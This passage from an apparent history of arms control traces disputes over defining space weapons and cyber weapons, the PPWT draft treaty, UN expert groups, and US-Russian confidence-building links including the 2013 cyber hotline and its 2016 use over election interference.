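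The 2008 text defines a weapon in outer space as a "device placed in outer space" and "specially produced or converted" to destroy, damage or disrupt objects in space, on Earth or in the atmosphere, or to harm people or the biosphere. The revised text, which Borodavkin and Wu (2014) sent to the CD in *Letter dated 10 June 2014*, drops "specially" and adds components of space objects to the definition. Both versions classify a weapon by its location and intended purpose, so a missile on a launcher in Alaska or Xinjiang does not qualify, even if it can destroy a satellite.

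A device counts as "placed" in space if it circles the Earth at least once, follows part of an orbit before leaving it, or stays in space permanently. An interceptor fired straight up at a satellite passes through space without entering orbit, and so do long-range nuclear missiles on their way to a target. None of the nuclear powers would have signed a treaty that banned those missiles, so the definition had to exclude them. The definition also allowed ground-launched antisatellite missiles.

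The definition of force changed most. In 2008 it covered "any hostile actions" against space objects, including temporary disruption and deliberate changes to a satellite's orbit. The 2014 definition covered "any action intended to inflict damage" on an object under another state's control, and no longer mentioned disruption or changes of orbit.

To take effect, both versions also needed ratification by twenty states, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Russia and China therefore could not have bypassed the United States by taking the text to a friendlier forum.

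### Two satellites destroyed, 2007 and 2008

On 11 January 2007 China destroyed one of its own old weather satellites, about 850 kilometres up, with a ground-launched missile. The collision produced more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track from the ground. At that height the air is so thin that much of the wreckage will stay in orbit for decades.

On 20 February 2008, eight days after Lavrov's speech, a US Navy ship shot down a failed American reconnaissance satellite at about 250 kilometres, using an interceptor designed for missile defence. The US government said it wanted to keep the satellite's toxic fuel from reaching the ground. Critics suspected a weapons test, and the Stimson Center's *Russia and China Propose Treaty Banning Space Weapons*, written before the interception, called it one in its headline. Trackers catalogued about 170 pieces of debris, all of which had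 fallen out of orbit by the end of 2009.

The American operation left much less debris, but the two were legally alike because each state hit its own satellite with a missile that never entered orbit. The American ambassador to the CD, Rocca (2008), pointed out in *Letter dated 19 August 2008* that the PPWT could be read as permitting the Chinese test, since destroying one's own satellite is hardly a "hostile" act. She did not mention that the same reading would cover the American interception six months earlier. The 2014 revision removed any doubt by limiting the definition of "use of force" to attacks on other states' objects.

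### American objections and the replies to them

American diplomats returned most often to the objection in Rocca's analysis that the proposed ban would let states go on developing, testing and deploying antisatellite missiles, lasers and jammers on land, at sea and in the air. If those could do the same job as weapons in orbit, she argued, banning the orbital ones would achieve nothing.

The draft also allowed states to build orbital weapons and keep them in storage. A party could test them on flights that stopped short of orbit, give six months' notice of withdrawal, and then launch the whole stock, which arms controllers call "breakout". The draft had no verification system, only the possibility of a later protocol. Rocca added that Russian officials had admitted, in an informal CD discussion in 2007, that verifying an antisatellite ban was unrealistic.

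She also objected that the draft preserved the right of self-defence under the UN Charter, because a state might invoke that right to destroy a satellite without breaking the treaty. The point is fair but awkward for an American diplomat to make, because in 1979 the United States had offered to reaffirm the Charter right as a safer alternative to the Soviet exception for "hostile acts".

Russia and China met several of Rocca's more technical complaints in their 2014 draft. The 2008 draft, *Treaty on the Prevention of the Placement of Weapons in Outer Space*, let a majority of parties amend the treaty. It also gave the treaty's executive body power to "take measures to put an end to the violation", in the English version on the Chinese Foreign Ministry's website. The 2014 draft required consensus for amendments and let the body refer unresolved disputes to the General Assembly or the Security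 Council. Rocca had also asked whether merely developing an antisatellite weapon, or flying close to a satellite, might count as a threat. Under the new text, a threat had to be a clear expression of intent to cause damage.

None of this changed the US position. In September 2014 Ambassador Robert Wood told the CD that the draft "remains fundamentally flawed". According to Foust's report for SpaceNews, Wood objected, much as Rocca had, that the draft lacked verification, did not limit stockpiling, and did not stop states from building ground-based antisatellite weapons, which he considered the most pressing danger.

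Reitmann notes that the sponsors replied in a joint paper of August 2009 that firing a ground-based weapon at another country's satellite would be a use of force, which the treaty prohibited. Liu, a Chinese foreign ministry official, went further in *PPWT*, a set of slides from after the revision, and claimed that the ban on use would remove any motive for developing such weapons. That seems optimistic, because governments keep weapons they have promised not to use first, partly in case another country breaks the promise. A military that may keep its missiles and practise with them also loses very little until a war begins.

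Liu argued that the Outer Space Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) had both done without verification, and that negotiations could create the conditions for it later. The Outer Space Treaty is a reasonable example, since no one is known to have kept nuclear weapons in orbit. The BWC is an odd choice, because the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining it.

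At the September 2014 session, Russia's delegate also suggested that states which disagreed with the whole concept could propose a written alternative. The United States instead recommended voluntary measures. China had already said in its Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Outer Space* (2009) that it welcomed confidence-building measures (CBMs), but that they could only supplement a binding treaty.

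Rocca's paper suggests that even a better draft was unlikely to win US support. She wrote that no effectively verifiable ban was possible on weapons in space or on antisatellite weapons based on Earth. The United States was therefore criticising the PPWT for omitting systems that, by its own account, no treaty could usefully cover. She also wrote that the United States had consistently opposed limits on its military activity in space for thirty years, even though Jimmy Carter's negotiators were in Helsinki discussing limits on antisatellite weapons in 1978, thirty years earlier.

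### Four objects and two definitions

The table shows what was at stake by applying two definitions of a space weapon to particular objects. The first is the definition in the 2014 text of the PPWT. The second is the obvious alternative, a definition by effect, which covers anything that can destroy, damage or disrupt a satellite, wherever it is based and whatever its builders intended. The comparison leaves aside self-defence.

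| Object | PPWT (2014) | Definition by effect | Whose forces would feel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-launched interceptor | Legal to build, deploy and test on one's own satellite; illegal to fire at another party's | A weapon | PPWT: nobody's in peacetime. By effect: China, India, Russia and the United States |
| Servicing craft with a robotic arm | Legal unless someone built or converted it to do harm | A weapon | PPWT: hardly anyone's. By effect: every operator, including companies |
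| Ground jammer | Legal to own, and probably to use if nothing breaks | A weapon | PPWT: nobody's. By effect: most modern armed forces |
| Orbital missile-defence interceptor | Illegal to place in orbit | A weapon if it can also hit satellites | Mainly the United States under both |

Four countries have shown that they can destroy a satellite with a missile launched from Earth, according to Secure World Foundation's *Direct-Ascent Antisatellite Missile Tests*. A definition of space weapons based on their effect would cover all four countries' missiles. It would also cover much of America's existing missile defences, because the interceptor used to destroy a satellite in 2008 was built to stop missiles.

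How the PPWT applies to a servicing craft depends on intentions that nobody outside the project can see. Reitmann gives the example of a debris-removal vehicle whose arm could just as easily push or break a working satellite. The 2008 text at least prohibited deliberately changing another satellite's orbit. Under the 2014 text, a state that towed a rival's satellite intact into a useless orbit could argue that it had inflicted no damage. Soviet negotiators had worried about this sort of displacement in 1979, when they objected to the Space Shuttle.

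Jamming a satellite's signal for an hour was a use of force under the 2008 wording, because it was a temporary disruption, but it probably is not under the 2014 wording. Yet the same jammer mounted on a satellite would be a forbidden weapon, because it was built to disrupt. Reitmann writes that China, Russia and the United States all operate satellites that can interfere with others' signals. If so, the draft's sponsors might have had to give up some of their own equipment.

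The orbital interceptor is the clearest case. The draft's definition of a weapon covers devices built to harm objects in space, in the atmosphere or on the ground, and a missile is always in one of those places. But a missile in flight never enters orbit, so it is not an "outer space object", and shooting it down would not be a use of force under the draft. The draft would therefore prohibit stationing the interceptor in orbit but not firing it at a missile. Washington had been interested in such weapons since Ronald Reagan's presidency, and Moscow had been trying to stop them for just as long.

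The PPWT tightly restricts weapons in orbit, where the United States had most to lose, but only loosely restricts weapons on the ground, where Russia and China had workable ways to threaten American satellites. Defining a space weapon by its effect treats the countries more evenly, but is unworkable because any satellite with enough fuel can ram another. According to a United Nations summary of a 2022 debate, the Dutch representative likewise argued that regulating capabilities was not feasible because any space object could serve as a weapon.

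### Voluntary measures, 2008–2015

In December 2008 the European Union tried to avoid the dispute over definitions by proposing a voluntary international code of conduct that would not define a space weapon. States would promise to limit debris, notify one another of risky activities and not damage space objects without justification. Early in 2012 the Obama administration said it would not sign the European draft, after pressure from senators who feared any restriction on American forces in space. It continued to help with the wording, and in June 2014 an American official told the Conference on Disarmament that the United States fully supported finishing the code that year.

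Russia and China opposed the EU's voluntary code, complaining, among other things, that the Europeans were running the process outside the UN. Other countries resented being consulted late or thought that a voluntary code would distract from a treaty. The EU held its last consultations in 2015 and then dropped the project. Even voluntary rules can be hard to agree on. Russia and China had no major objection to the code's central promise, which resembled the ban on the use of force in their own proposed treaty, the PPWT, but they did not want an EU initiative to replace that treaty.

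A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on space did better, adopting a report by consensus in July 2013. Its fifteen members, mostly from countries with space programmes, recommended that states exchange information about their military space activities, give notice of launches and dangerous re-entries, and invite one another to visit launch sites. All these measures were voluntary.

Russia and China had sponsored the group of experts along with European states, and the United States later came to support it. It helped that the experts did not have to define a weapon. They also presented confidence-building measures as useful in themselves and as a possible basis for a treaty, so neither camp had to give up its position. Governments still cite the group's report, but much of it repeats earlier work, including a 1993 UN study, and Reitmann finds that states have done little to carry it out.

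### The expert group of 2018–19

Russia promoted a pledge not to be the first to place weapons in space, and from 2014 the General Assembly regularly endorsed it. The United States voted against the resolution in November 2015 because it did not cover ground-based weapons, The Moscow Times (2015) reported. In 2017 Russia and China persuaded the Assembly to create another Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on space, this time to discuss what a binding treaty should contain.

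Relations between the United States and Russia were poor by 2018. That year, according to Shephard Media's *US dismisses 'hypocritical' draft space weapons treaty*, American officials attacked the draft treaty (PPWT) at the Conference on Disarmament and accused Russia of developing antisatellite weapons itself. The Russian delegate hinted that the Americans were trying to draw attention away from President Donald Trump's plan for a Space Force.

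The experts nevertheless came close to a consensus report in 2019. By Reitmann's account, they agreed on a fair amount, including that any measure, binding or not, must be effectively verifiable, which the United States had long demanded. But the United States thought the draft report looked too much like a treaty and feared that accepting it would imply a willingness to negotiate on the basis of the PPWT. The group ended without an agreed report, and its chair issued a personal summary.

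The later group covered much the same subject as the 2013 group, and both worked by consensus. The 2013 experts could recommend good practices without deciding whether there should be a treaty, but the later group had to prepare for a treaty that one of the countries whose forces it would bind did not want.

### Was the dispute really about definitions?

Diplomats had good reason to find space weapons hard to define. Spacecraft that service satellites are useful but could also be used to do harm, and no wording separates the two uses in advance. Armed forces also use commercial satellites, which makes a definition even harder.

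The main dispute that blocked the treaty was over ground-launched interceptors and missile defences in orbit, which nobody seriously doubts are weapons, rather than over the hard cases. Washington wanted to keep the option of putting interceptors in orbit. Moscow and Beijing wanted to ban them without giving up the ground-based missiles that offset American strength in space. Each side favoured a definition of a space weapon that covered what the other had or might build.

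The Outer Space Treaty also suggests that states can agree to ban a weapon without defining it well if their interests align. The treaty bans "weapons of mass destruction" from orbit but neither defines them nor provides for inspections there. Both superpowers accepted it in 1967 because neither had much use for nuclear weapons in orbit. By contrast, Russia and China rewrote several clauses of the PPWT that Washington had criticised, but Washington rejected the revised draft too.

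So the impasse was mostly about interests. The definitions still matter, because a government that wanted a deal would have to decide what to do about the robotic arm. The PPWT does not resolve that problem convincingly, though the Russian Foreign Ministry (2025) still describes it as a basis for negotiations. From 2020, a growing number of other governments turned to rules about what states do in space, which apply to a servicing craft only when someone misuses it.

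## Russia's UN proposal and the dispute over what a cyber weapon is, 1998–2012

In September 1998, with the Conference on Disarmament (CD) deadlocked over space, Russia proposed at the UN that governments consider banning the most dangerous "information weapons", meaning tools for attacking another country's computer systems and perhaps also its public opinion. Russia got the issue a permanent place on the UN agenda but did not get a ban, because governments could not agree on what an information weapon was and the United States did not want a treaty on the subject.

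### The letter and the resolution

Russia's foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, made the proposal. Lavrov (1998), then ambassador to the UN, passed it to the Secretary-General in *Letter dated 23 September 1998 from the Permanent Representative*. Ivanov conceded that the threat was perhaps only potential for now, but he wrote that an information weapon might be comparable in destructive effect to weapons of mass destruction, and he warned of a new arms race.

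The attached draft resolution invited all member states to give their views on military uses of information technology and on how to define "information weapon" and "information war". It also asked whether to develop "international legal regimes to prohibit the development, production or use" of the most dangerous information weapons, and whether to set up an international centre to monitor threats to networks. Russia sent the draft to the First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security for the General Assembly, and so presented computer attacks as an arms control problem from the start.

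The text became much weaker within six weeks. When Russia introduced it in the committee on 28 October, the United Nations (1998) press summary mentioned legal regimes to secure networks and combat "information criminality", but no ban on weapons. By 2 November Russia had revised the draft again. That version, United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (1998), dropped the mention of weapons and military uses from its questions to governments and replaced the legal regimes with "international principles". The Assembly adopted this wording without a vote on 4 December (United Nations, *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications*, 1999). It also put the subject on the following year's agenda, which gave Moscow a reason to return to it every autumn.

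### Why Washington resisted a treaty

Few governments were interested at first. Besides Russia and the United States, only eight submitted views in 1999, and only Belarus and Cuba supported negotiations to restrict information warfare, according to *Is It Time for a Treaty on Information Warfare?* by Johnson, who had helped draft the Pentagon's legal assessment of such operations that year. The US government replied that it would be "premature" to formulate general principles and that the UN should begin with criminals and terrorists. Russia's conduct did not help its case. Johnson writes that Moscow "essentially stonewalled" American requests for help with several thousand intrusions into US military computers in early 1999 that seemed to come from Russian territory.

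Johnson doubted that anyone could write an arms control agreement for computer attacks in the near future. Governments had no monopoly on the tools, since powerful ones were free on the internet. Many tools had grown out of programs with legitimate uses, and the technology changed quickly. Verification seemed impossible to him, and he thought even a confidence-building measure (CBM) would require each country to open its national computer systems to the others. He was too pessimistic about CBMs, because the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed on in 2013 required no such access.

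He also admitted that few if any governments had worked out where their long-term interests lay, and that his own had not. The United States depended heavily on computers and had a lot to gain from a ban on attacking them, but it was also very good at attacking them. Nextgov's *DOD faces infowar controls* (January 1999) reported that the Russian initiative might force the Pentagon to consider international controls on its "strategic information warfare tools". Tikk and Kerttunen (2018), in *Parabasis*, conclude that Moscow wanted to offset the American lead in military computing, which the 1991 Gulf War had made obvious. They say it also wanted control over information at home, which it felt it had lost during its wars in Chechnya.

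Washington and its allies argued that the existing law of war was enough. In 2004 the United States and Britain told the UN that this law already covered the use of information technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China, International Law and Cyberspace*. The European Union had argued in 2001 that the First Committee should not be the main forum for the subject.

Johnson did think one narrow agreement might be "both useful and attainable". The parties would promise not to launch computer attacks on each other's systems for commanding strategic weapons or warning of missile attack. The idea had precedents in the ABM Treaty's protection of national technical means (NTM) and in a 1989 US-Soviet agreement that barred harmful interference with command networks when the two countries' forces operated close together in peacetime. Such a promise would have closely fitted the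 nuclear meaning of strategic stability. The UN debate instead covered every kind of information system and involved every member state, which made agreement much harder.

### Russian officers in Colorado

At the same time, the United States and Russia were cooperating on a narrower computer problem. Many older computers stored only the last two digits of the year, and nobody was sure what they would do when "99" became "00". Edward Warner, a senior Pentagon official, said that this "Y2K" fault could not launch a missile by accident. Garamone (1999) reports in *Russia, U.S. to Set Up Joint Early Warning Center* that the worry was a false alert, for example if the fault made a warning screen go blank or show missiles that did not exist.

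Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed in Moscow in September 1998, the month of Ivanov's letter, to create a permanent joint early warning centre in Russia. It could not be ready by the end of 1999, so the Americans offered a temporary one in Colorado Springs, and Russia accepted in February 1999. That spring, Russia froze military contacts in protest at NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. The two sides revived the plan in September, when their defence ministers were due to sign an agreement in Moscow, according to AFP's *US, Russian Sign Y2K Safeguard Pact* (1999).

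The Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability occupied a room at Peterson Air Force Base. The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that each crew had three American officers, three Russian officers and two American military translators. They watched launch data from the American warning system. If anything appeared, the officers were to consult each other and report to Moscow over a dedicated secure line. If Russia's warning system failed, officers there could call their colleagues in Colorado on the same line and ask what the American sensors showed (Los Angeles Times, *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center*). Nineteen Russian officers were at the base over New Year, and the night passed without a nuclear scare.

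By then, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions* notes, the two governments were quarrelling over the new war in Chechnya, yet the centre succeeded. The deadline probably mattered more than good relations, because neither government could postpone 1 January. Neither had caused the fault or could gain from it, so nobody had to accuse anyone or define a weapon. The arrangement was also easy for Moscow to accept. Warner said the centre could operate without Russian data, so Russia did not have to reveal how well its own warning system worked, and the arrangement would end by the middle of January.

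The permanent centre had none of these advantages. In June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin, Yeltsin's successor, signed a memorandum on a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. The two countries would give each other a "near real-time, continuous flow" of warning data, according to a US government report listed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) News*. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, told The Christian Science Monitor (*US and Russia nukes*) that the two warning systems combined would perform 20 to 70 percent better than either alone. But the agreement required both sides to supply data indefinitely and the Americans to equip a building on Russian soil. Disputes over taxes and legal liability delayed the work, there was no deadline for settling them, and the centre never opened.

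### Information security and cybersecurity

American officials usually speak of cybersecurity, by which they mean protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems, networks and data. Russian officials speak of "international information security", which also covers the content that networks carry. PIR Center's *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy* (2024) treats this as the basic difference between the two terms. A virus that shuts down a power station is a threat under both, but a foreign website that urges people to overthrow their government is a threat only under the Russian term.

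Russia's 1999 submission to the UN, which Tikk and Kerttunen cite, extended the idea of an information weapon to include the "mass manipulation of a State's population" to destabilise that state. Cuba complained in its own reply about states that used information to interfere in others' affairs. Johnson, who mentions the American stations Voice of America and Radio Martí in this context, correctly expected that no Western democracy would support legal limits on criticising other governments. The United States later cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects the right to receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". By 2004 the annual UN resolution required that any measures preserve the free flow of information.

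Tikk and Kerttunen trace Russia's broad vocabulary to American military doctrine of the mid-1990s, and Johnson counts psychological operations among the traditional parts of information warfare. American officers had planned to influence foreign populations as well as break into computers. Russia adopted the phrase "information warfare" and asked for a ban on both activities.

The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group then made up of Russia, China and four Central Asian states, wrote the broad meaning into a treaty in June 2009. Its members defined information war to include mass psychological manipulation intended to destabilise a society. They defined an information weapon as any technology, means or method used to wage such a war, which could include a newspaper. They also listed as a threat the spread of information harmful to other states' political systems or to their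 spiritual, moral and cultural life.

In September 2011 Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the UN a voluntary code of conduct with similar language. States would promise not to use ICTs for aggression or spread information weapons. They would also cooperate in curbing information that incited terrorism, secessionism or extremism, or that undermined other countries' political stability. Ten days later Russia published a draft convention that would have made similar commitments binding. It included limits on the spread of information weapons and recognised each state's right to govern its own "information space".

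Western governments saw the proposals as a request for international approval of censorship. That was a fair reading of the clauses on content, but the same documents also contained promises not to attack other countries' networks, which Western governments might have discussed separately. Russia and China had little reason to separate the two, because they regard foreign political content as a security threat in its own right, and a deal on networks alone would not have addressed it.

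### The same code in four places

Even without the dispute over content, a cyber weapon is hard to define as an object. A spy, a saboteur and a company testing its own defences may all break in with the same code. Code that would wreck one factory may do nothing in another, and it may stop working everywhere once the software's maker fixes the flaw it exploits. Inspectors would learn almost nothing from counting copies of the code, as they count missiles, because code is so easy to copy.

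Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, shows how widely definitions of a cyber weapon can differ. It spread through ordinary Windows computers but searched for a particular arrangement of industrial controllers. When it found one, it recorded normal readings, then changed the centrifuges' speed while replaying those readings to the operators. The table applies three definitions to copies of the same code.

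| Where the copy is | By tool: code able to damage machinery | By intent: built or used to do harm | By effect: causes serious damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| In an antivirus company's laboratory | A weapon | Depends on whether the builder's or the holder's intent counts | Not a weapon |
| On an office computer with no centrifuges | A weapon | A weapon, though meant for another target | Not a weapon |
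| Inside the Iranian plant, recording readings | A weapon | A weapon, but it may look like espionage | Not yet a weapon |
| Inside the plant, changing speeds | A weapon | A weapon | A weapon |

Defining a cyber weapon by the tool would class antivirus researchers as arms dealers. The definition may also have to cover the legitimate engineering software for the controllers, since an insider could use it to send a centrifuge the same destructive commands.

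Defining a cyber weapon by intent has the same weakness as the Russian–Chinese draft treaty on space weapons, which depends on what a device's builders meant it to do. Stuxnet's purpose was easy to infer because its code checked for specific equipment before acting, but most intrusions leave much less evidence of their purpose. Governments also rarely admit to important operations. In *Cyber Security without Cyber War*, O'Connell (2012) could describe the operation against Iran's nuclear programme only as "likely" the work of the United States and Israel.

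The definition by effect is the clearest of the three, but it identifies a weapon only after the damage is done. It therefore can't support a ban on possession, though it suits a rule about use. Koh (2012), in a speech as the US State Department's legal adviser, took this approach. He rejected the idea that cyberspace was a "law-free" zone and said that cyber activities causing death, injury or significant destruction would probably count as a use of force. If the United States did help to make Stuxnet, this test could implicate his own government, since the wrecked centrifuges might well count as significant destruction.

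Koh's approach also left Washington free to build whatever cyber tools it wanted. The National Academies' *Alternative Futures* describes the American position as placing no constraints on cyberattack beyond the law of armed conflict and related customary law. The practical difficulties were real, and they were worse for cyber weapons than for weapons in space, where inspectors could at least look at a rocket. But they also supported a policy that suited the United States, which had the strongest capabilities.

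### Two groups of experts, 2004–2010

The first cyber Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) met in 2004 and 2005. Its fifteen members were supposed to study threats to information security and ways to cooperate against them, but they could not agree on a report. The chair, the Russian diplomat Andrey Krutskikh, said afterwards that even with translation the members "spoke different languages" on the essential issues. He blamed the lack of agreed definitions and conflicting interpretations of international law, in an explanation that Tikk and Kerttunen quote. The members also disagreed about whether to discuss information content or only infrastructure. In the autumn of 2005 the United States cast the only vote against Russia's annual resolution, and it voted against the resolution in each of the next three years.

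The second cyber GGE, also with fifteen members, agreed on a report in July 2010. By then, two attacks had made the danger more credible. In 2007, during a dispute with Russia over a Soviet war memorial, floods of traffic knocked Estonian banks, newspapers and government sites offline. Georgian government sites suffered similar attacks during the war with Russia in August 2008. Before these attacks, Russia had to persuade many states that the topic mattered at all, Kerstin Vignard of the UN's disarmament research institute recalls in Mueller (2017), *ICTs in the Context of International Peace and Security*. Estonia now had a seat in the group and could make its own case for addressing the threat, though it disagreed with Russia about who posed it.

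American policy had changed too. The Obama administration wanted better relations with Moscow and stopped opposing the annual resolution in 2009. This probably mattered at least as much as the attacks, since under the consensus rule an American objection would have blocked the report.

The experts also attempted less. They called threats to information security among the most serious challenges of the century and recommended further talks on norms for states' use of ICTs, along with CBMs and exchanges of information. They did not call for a treaty or settle how international law applied, a question the next cyber groups took up. James Lewis, the group's rapporteur, who also wrote Lewis (2013) in *Cyber Index*, later told the conference described by Mueller that only one state had insisted on helping poorer countries protect their networks, and that the others accepted this as part of a bargain.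 The experts also turned the dispute that had defeated the first group into a recommendation that governments look for common terms and definitions.

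## The US–Russia cyber hotline and confidence-building measures, 2013–2016

The second UN group of cyber experts recommended confidence-building measures (CBMs) in 2010, and the United States and Russia agreed on some three years later. On 17 June 2013, at a Group of Eight summit in Northern Ireland, Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin announced three links for discussing computer incidents. One ran through the two countries' Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres. Its first known use for a cyber matter was on 31 October 2016, eight days before the US presidential election, when the White House wrote to Moscow about hacking aimed at the vote.

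### The package of June 2013

*Joint Statement by President Barack Obama and President Vladimir V. Putin* (2013) describes each link in a single sentence. The White House fact sheet *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* gives more detail about who would be at each end.

| Link | American end | Russian end | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer emergency response teams | US-CERT, in the Department of Homeland Security | Its Russian counterpart | Regular exchange of technical data on malware that seems to come from the other country |
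| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (NRRCs) | State Department | Ministry of Defence | Formal inquiries about serious incidents |
| Secure voice line | White House Cybersecurity Coordinator | Deputy secretary of the Security Council | Direct conversation in a crisis |

Suppose malware from a server in St Petersburg turned up at an American power company. The emergency teams could exchange its technical traces so that engineers in both countries could block it. If the malware began to shut down substations, Washington could ask Moscow through the NRRCs what it knew. If American officials were considering retaliation, the Cybersecurity Coordinator could speak to the deputy secretary directly.

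The presidents also created a working group to assess new threats and propose further joint measures. It was part of the Bilateral Presidential Commission, through which the two governments cooperated on many subjects. The American and Russian armed forces had already exchanged unclassified papers on cyber strategy.

The two governments reached this agreement without settling their argument over what a cyber weapon was. Their joint statement referred to threats "to or in the use of" information and communications technologies (ICTs), a phrase each side could read in its own way. The statement does not use the word "cyber", though the White House used it freely in its fact sheet.

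The measures did not require either side to give up any capability. Arms Control Law's *Call Me, Maybe* (2013), a legal commentary published that week, noted that they restrained neither espionage nor the development of military cyber tools. It called them a "test case" for whether arms control methods could help in a different field. The modest terms probably explain how the two presidents could announce a cyber agreement less than two weeks after newspapers first reported on Edward Snowden's leaks about American electronic spying.

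### Why they used a nuclear link

The NRRCs grew out of a 1983 proposal by a group of Americans around Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner. The group recommended centres where the superpowers could watch for events that might lead to a nuclear incident, discuss their nuclear doctrines and work together if terrorists obtained a nuclear weapon. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes how the plan narrowed in negotiation. American diplomats suggested various roles for the centres, including giving notice of military exercises, but the Soviet delegation wanted to confine them to nuclear matters. Under the agreement of 15 September 1987, the centres would mainly exchange the notifications that arms control treaties required.

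By 1997 the American centre had expanded beyond that narrow job to handle messages about conventional forces and chemical weapons. For the cyber measures, the two governments therefore only had to add a new category of message to a system their officials used every day.

The White House said it chose the centres because they were staffed around the clock and the two governments needed secure and reliable communication. Time reported in 2023 that the American officers work in a windowless room on the fifth floor of the State Department. Their messages to Moscow travel by both satellite and undersea cable, and they have two back-up sites. Staff at both centres test the line every two hours so that both governments know in a crisis whether the equipment works.

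Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that such a link needs someone to receive the message and quickly pass it to the right agencies. They cite a near-disaster from 1995. Norwegian scientists told the Russian Foreign Ministry that they were about to launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the officers who ran Russia's missile warning system. When the rocket appeared on their screens, President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used to order a nuclear launch. A notice sent to the NRRC in the Ministry of Defence would probably have prevented the alarm.

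A dedicated link is also useful in a cyber incident because the recipient can trust where a message came from. If hackers have broken into government networks, an ordinary e-mail from the other side's officials may be a forgery.

The most famous NRRC message, sent on 11 September 2001, was unrelated to any treaty. The United States had put its forces on high alert after the attacks on New York and Washington, and the Pentagon's military line to Moscow was down, so Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the NRRC to tell the Russians that the alert was "not directed at Russia".

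### How a message travels

In October 2016 the White House decided to write to Moscow. The Washington Post columnist David Ignatius, quoted in VOA's fact-check *Kremlin*, reported that officials used a template for crisis communication. Watch officers at the State Department could then send the text to the Ministry of Defence by encrypted e-mail, with technical data attached.

The ministry's staff had to find someone who could answer. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Ready to Publish Correspondence on Alleged U.S. Election Interference, Official Says* (2018), the computer incident centre of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, analysed the American data and sent the answer. When a reply reaches the State Department, watch officers translate it and send it to the agencies concerned.

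Under the published terms, Obama and Putin "authorized the use" of the link but did not require either government to report incidents or reply to messages, and they set no deadline for replies. The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 was stricter because it required immediate notification in some cases.

American news reports in 2016 called the link the "red phone", though one of them, from NBC Philadelphia, also explained that it carried e-mail. *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016), on the blog Electrospaces, traces the confusion. The leaders' hotline between Washington and Moscow, set up in 1963, is a separate system and has never been a telephone either. It began as a teletype, switched to fax in 1988 and has carried e-mail since 2008. The American military did have red telephones, but officials used them to reach their own command centres.

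Asked about the "red phone", Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, added to the confusion by calling it an ordinary closed line for phone calls between heads of state. VOA rated this false, but then gave the history of the 1963 hotline as if it were the same system as the NRRC link.

### The working group and Crimea

The working group first met in Washington on 21 and 22 November 2013. Michael Daniel, the White House Cybersecurity Coordinator, and Nikolay Klimashin, a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, led the meeting. The new voice line was meant for officials like them, so the people using it would already have met. One of the coordinators was Andrey Krutskikh, who had chaired the failed UN cyber group of 2004–2005.

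The delegations discussed how to implement the June measures and promote similar ones in regional bodies, as well as norms of state behaviour, crime and military uses of ICTs. They agreed to meet regularly. According to the White House's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting of the U.S.-Russia Bilateral Presidential Commission* (2013), the measures were meant to "enhance strategic stability". The two governments thus treated computer incidents as part of strategic stability, the subject of their nuclear talks, but discussed them in a separate group.

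Four months later Russia annexed Crimea. Washington froze the presidential commission in response, and the working group stopped with it.

Officials from the two countries met again in Geneva on 21 and 22 April 2016. Daniel was to lead the American side, and Sergei Buravlyov, another deputy secretary of the Security Council, was to lead the Russian side (TASS, *Russia, US to discuss trust-building measures in cyber security, says source*). A State Department official told SC Magazine that the meeting was "not a restart" of the working group but would review the 2013 measures (*U.S., Russian officials to meet this week on cybersecurity issues, State Dept*). Russian officials suggested that cyber relations were returning to normal, according to a CNN report carried by UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency. By then the FBI had been warning the Democratic National Committee (DNC) for months that hackers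 were targeting its network or had already broken in.

The NRRC link outlasted the working group because it shared staff and equipment with the channel for daily New START traffic, which both governments still wanted. Closing the NRRCs would have interrupted that traffic. The working group depended on a commission that existed to improve relations, and Washington could show its anger over Crimea by suspending the group without losing much.

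### The eight messages of 2016

Starting in June 2016, someone using the name Guccifer 2.0 published documents stolen from the DNC, and in July WikiLeaks posted about 20,000 of the committee's e-mails. On 7 October the director of national intelligence and the secretary of homeland security publicly accused the Russian government of directing the thefts. They also reported scanning and probing of state election systems, mostly from servers operated by a Russian company, but said they could not yet attribute this activity to the Russian government.

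The third volume of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* gives the fullest public account of what happened next on the cyber link. It lists at least five direct American warnings to Russia before the election. CIA director John Brennan warned the head of the FSB by telephone on 4 August. Obama confronted Putin at a summit in China on 5 September. On 7 October Susan Rice, the national security adviser, gave the Russian ambassador a letter from Obama that threatened serious economic consequences. Secretary of State John Kerry raised the matter with the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov. The last warning was the message sent over the NRRC link.

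Accounts differ on what the message covered. A White House statement quoted in CyberScoop's *Washington believes they stopped Russian hackers with a press release* mentioned only activity against state election systems. The Senate committee, which obtained the correspondence from the State Department, found that the message also alluded to the public accusation of 7 October, which covered the stolen e-mails. A senior official told NBC that one passage read, "International law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace." The message was partly an inquiry, because Washington had not yet decided who was probing the election systems, and partly a warning to the government it suspected.

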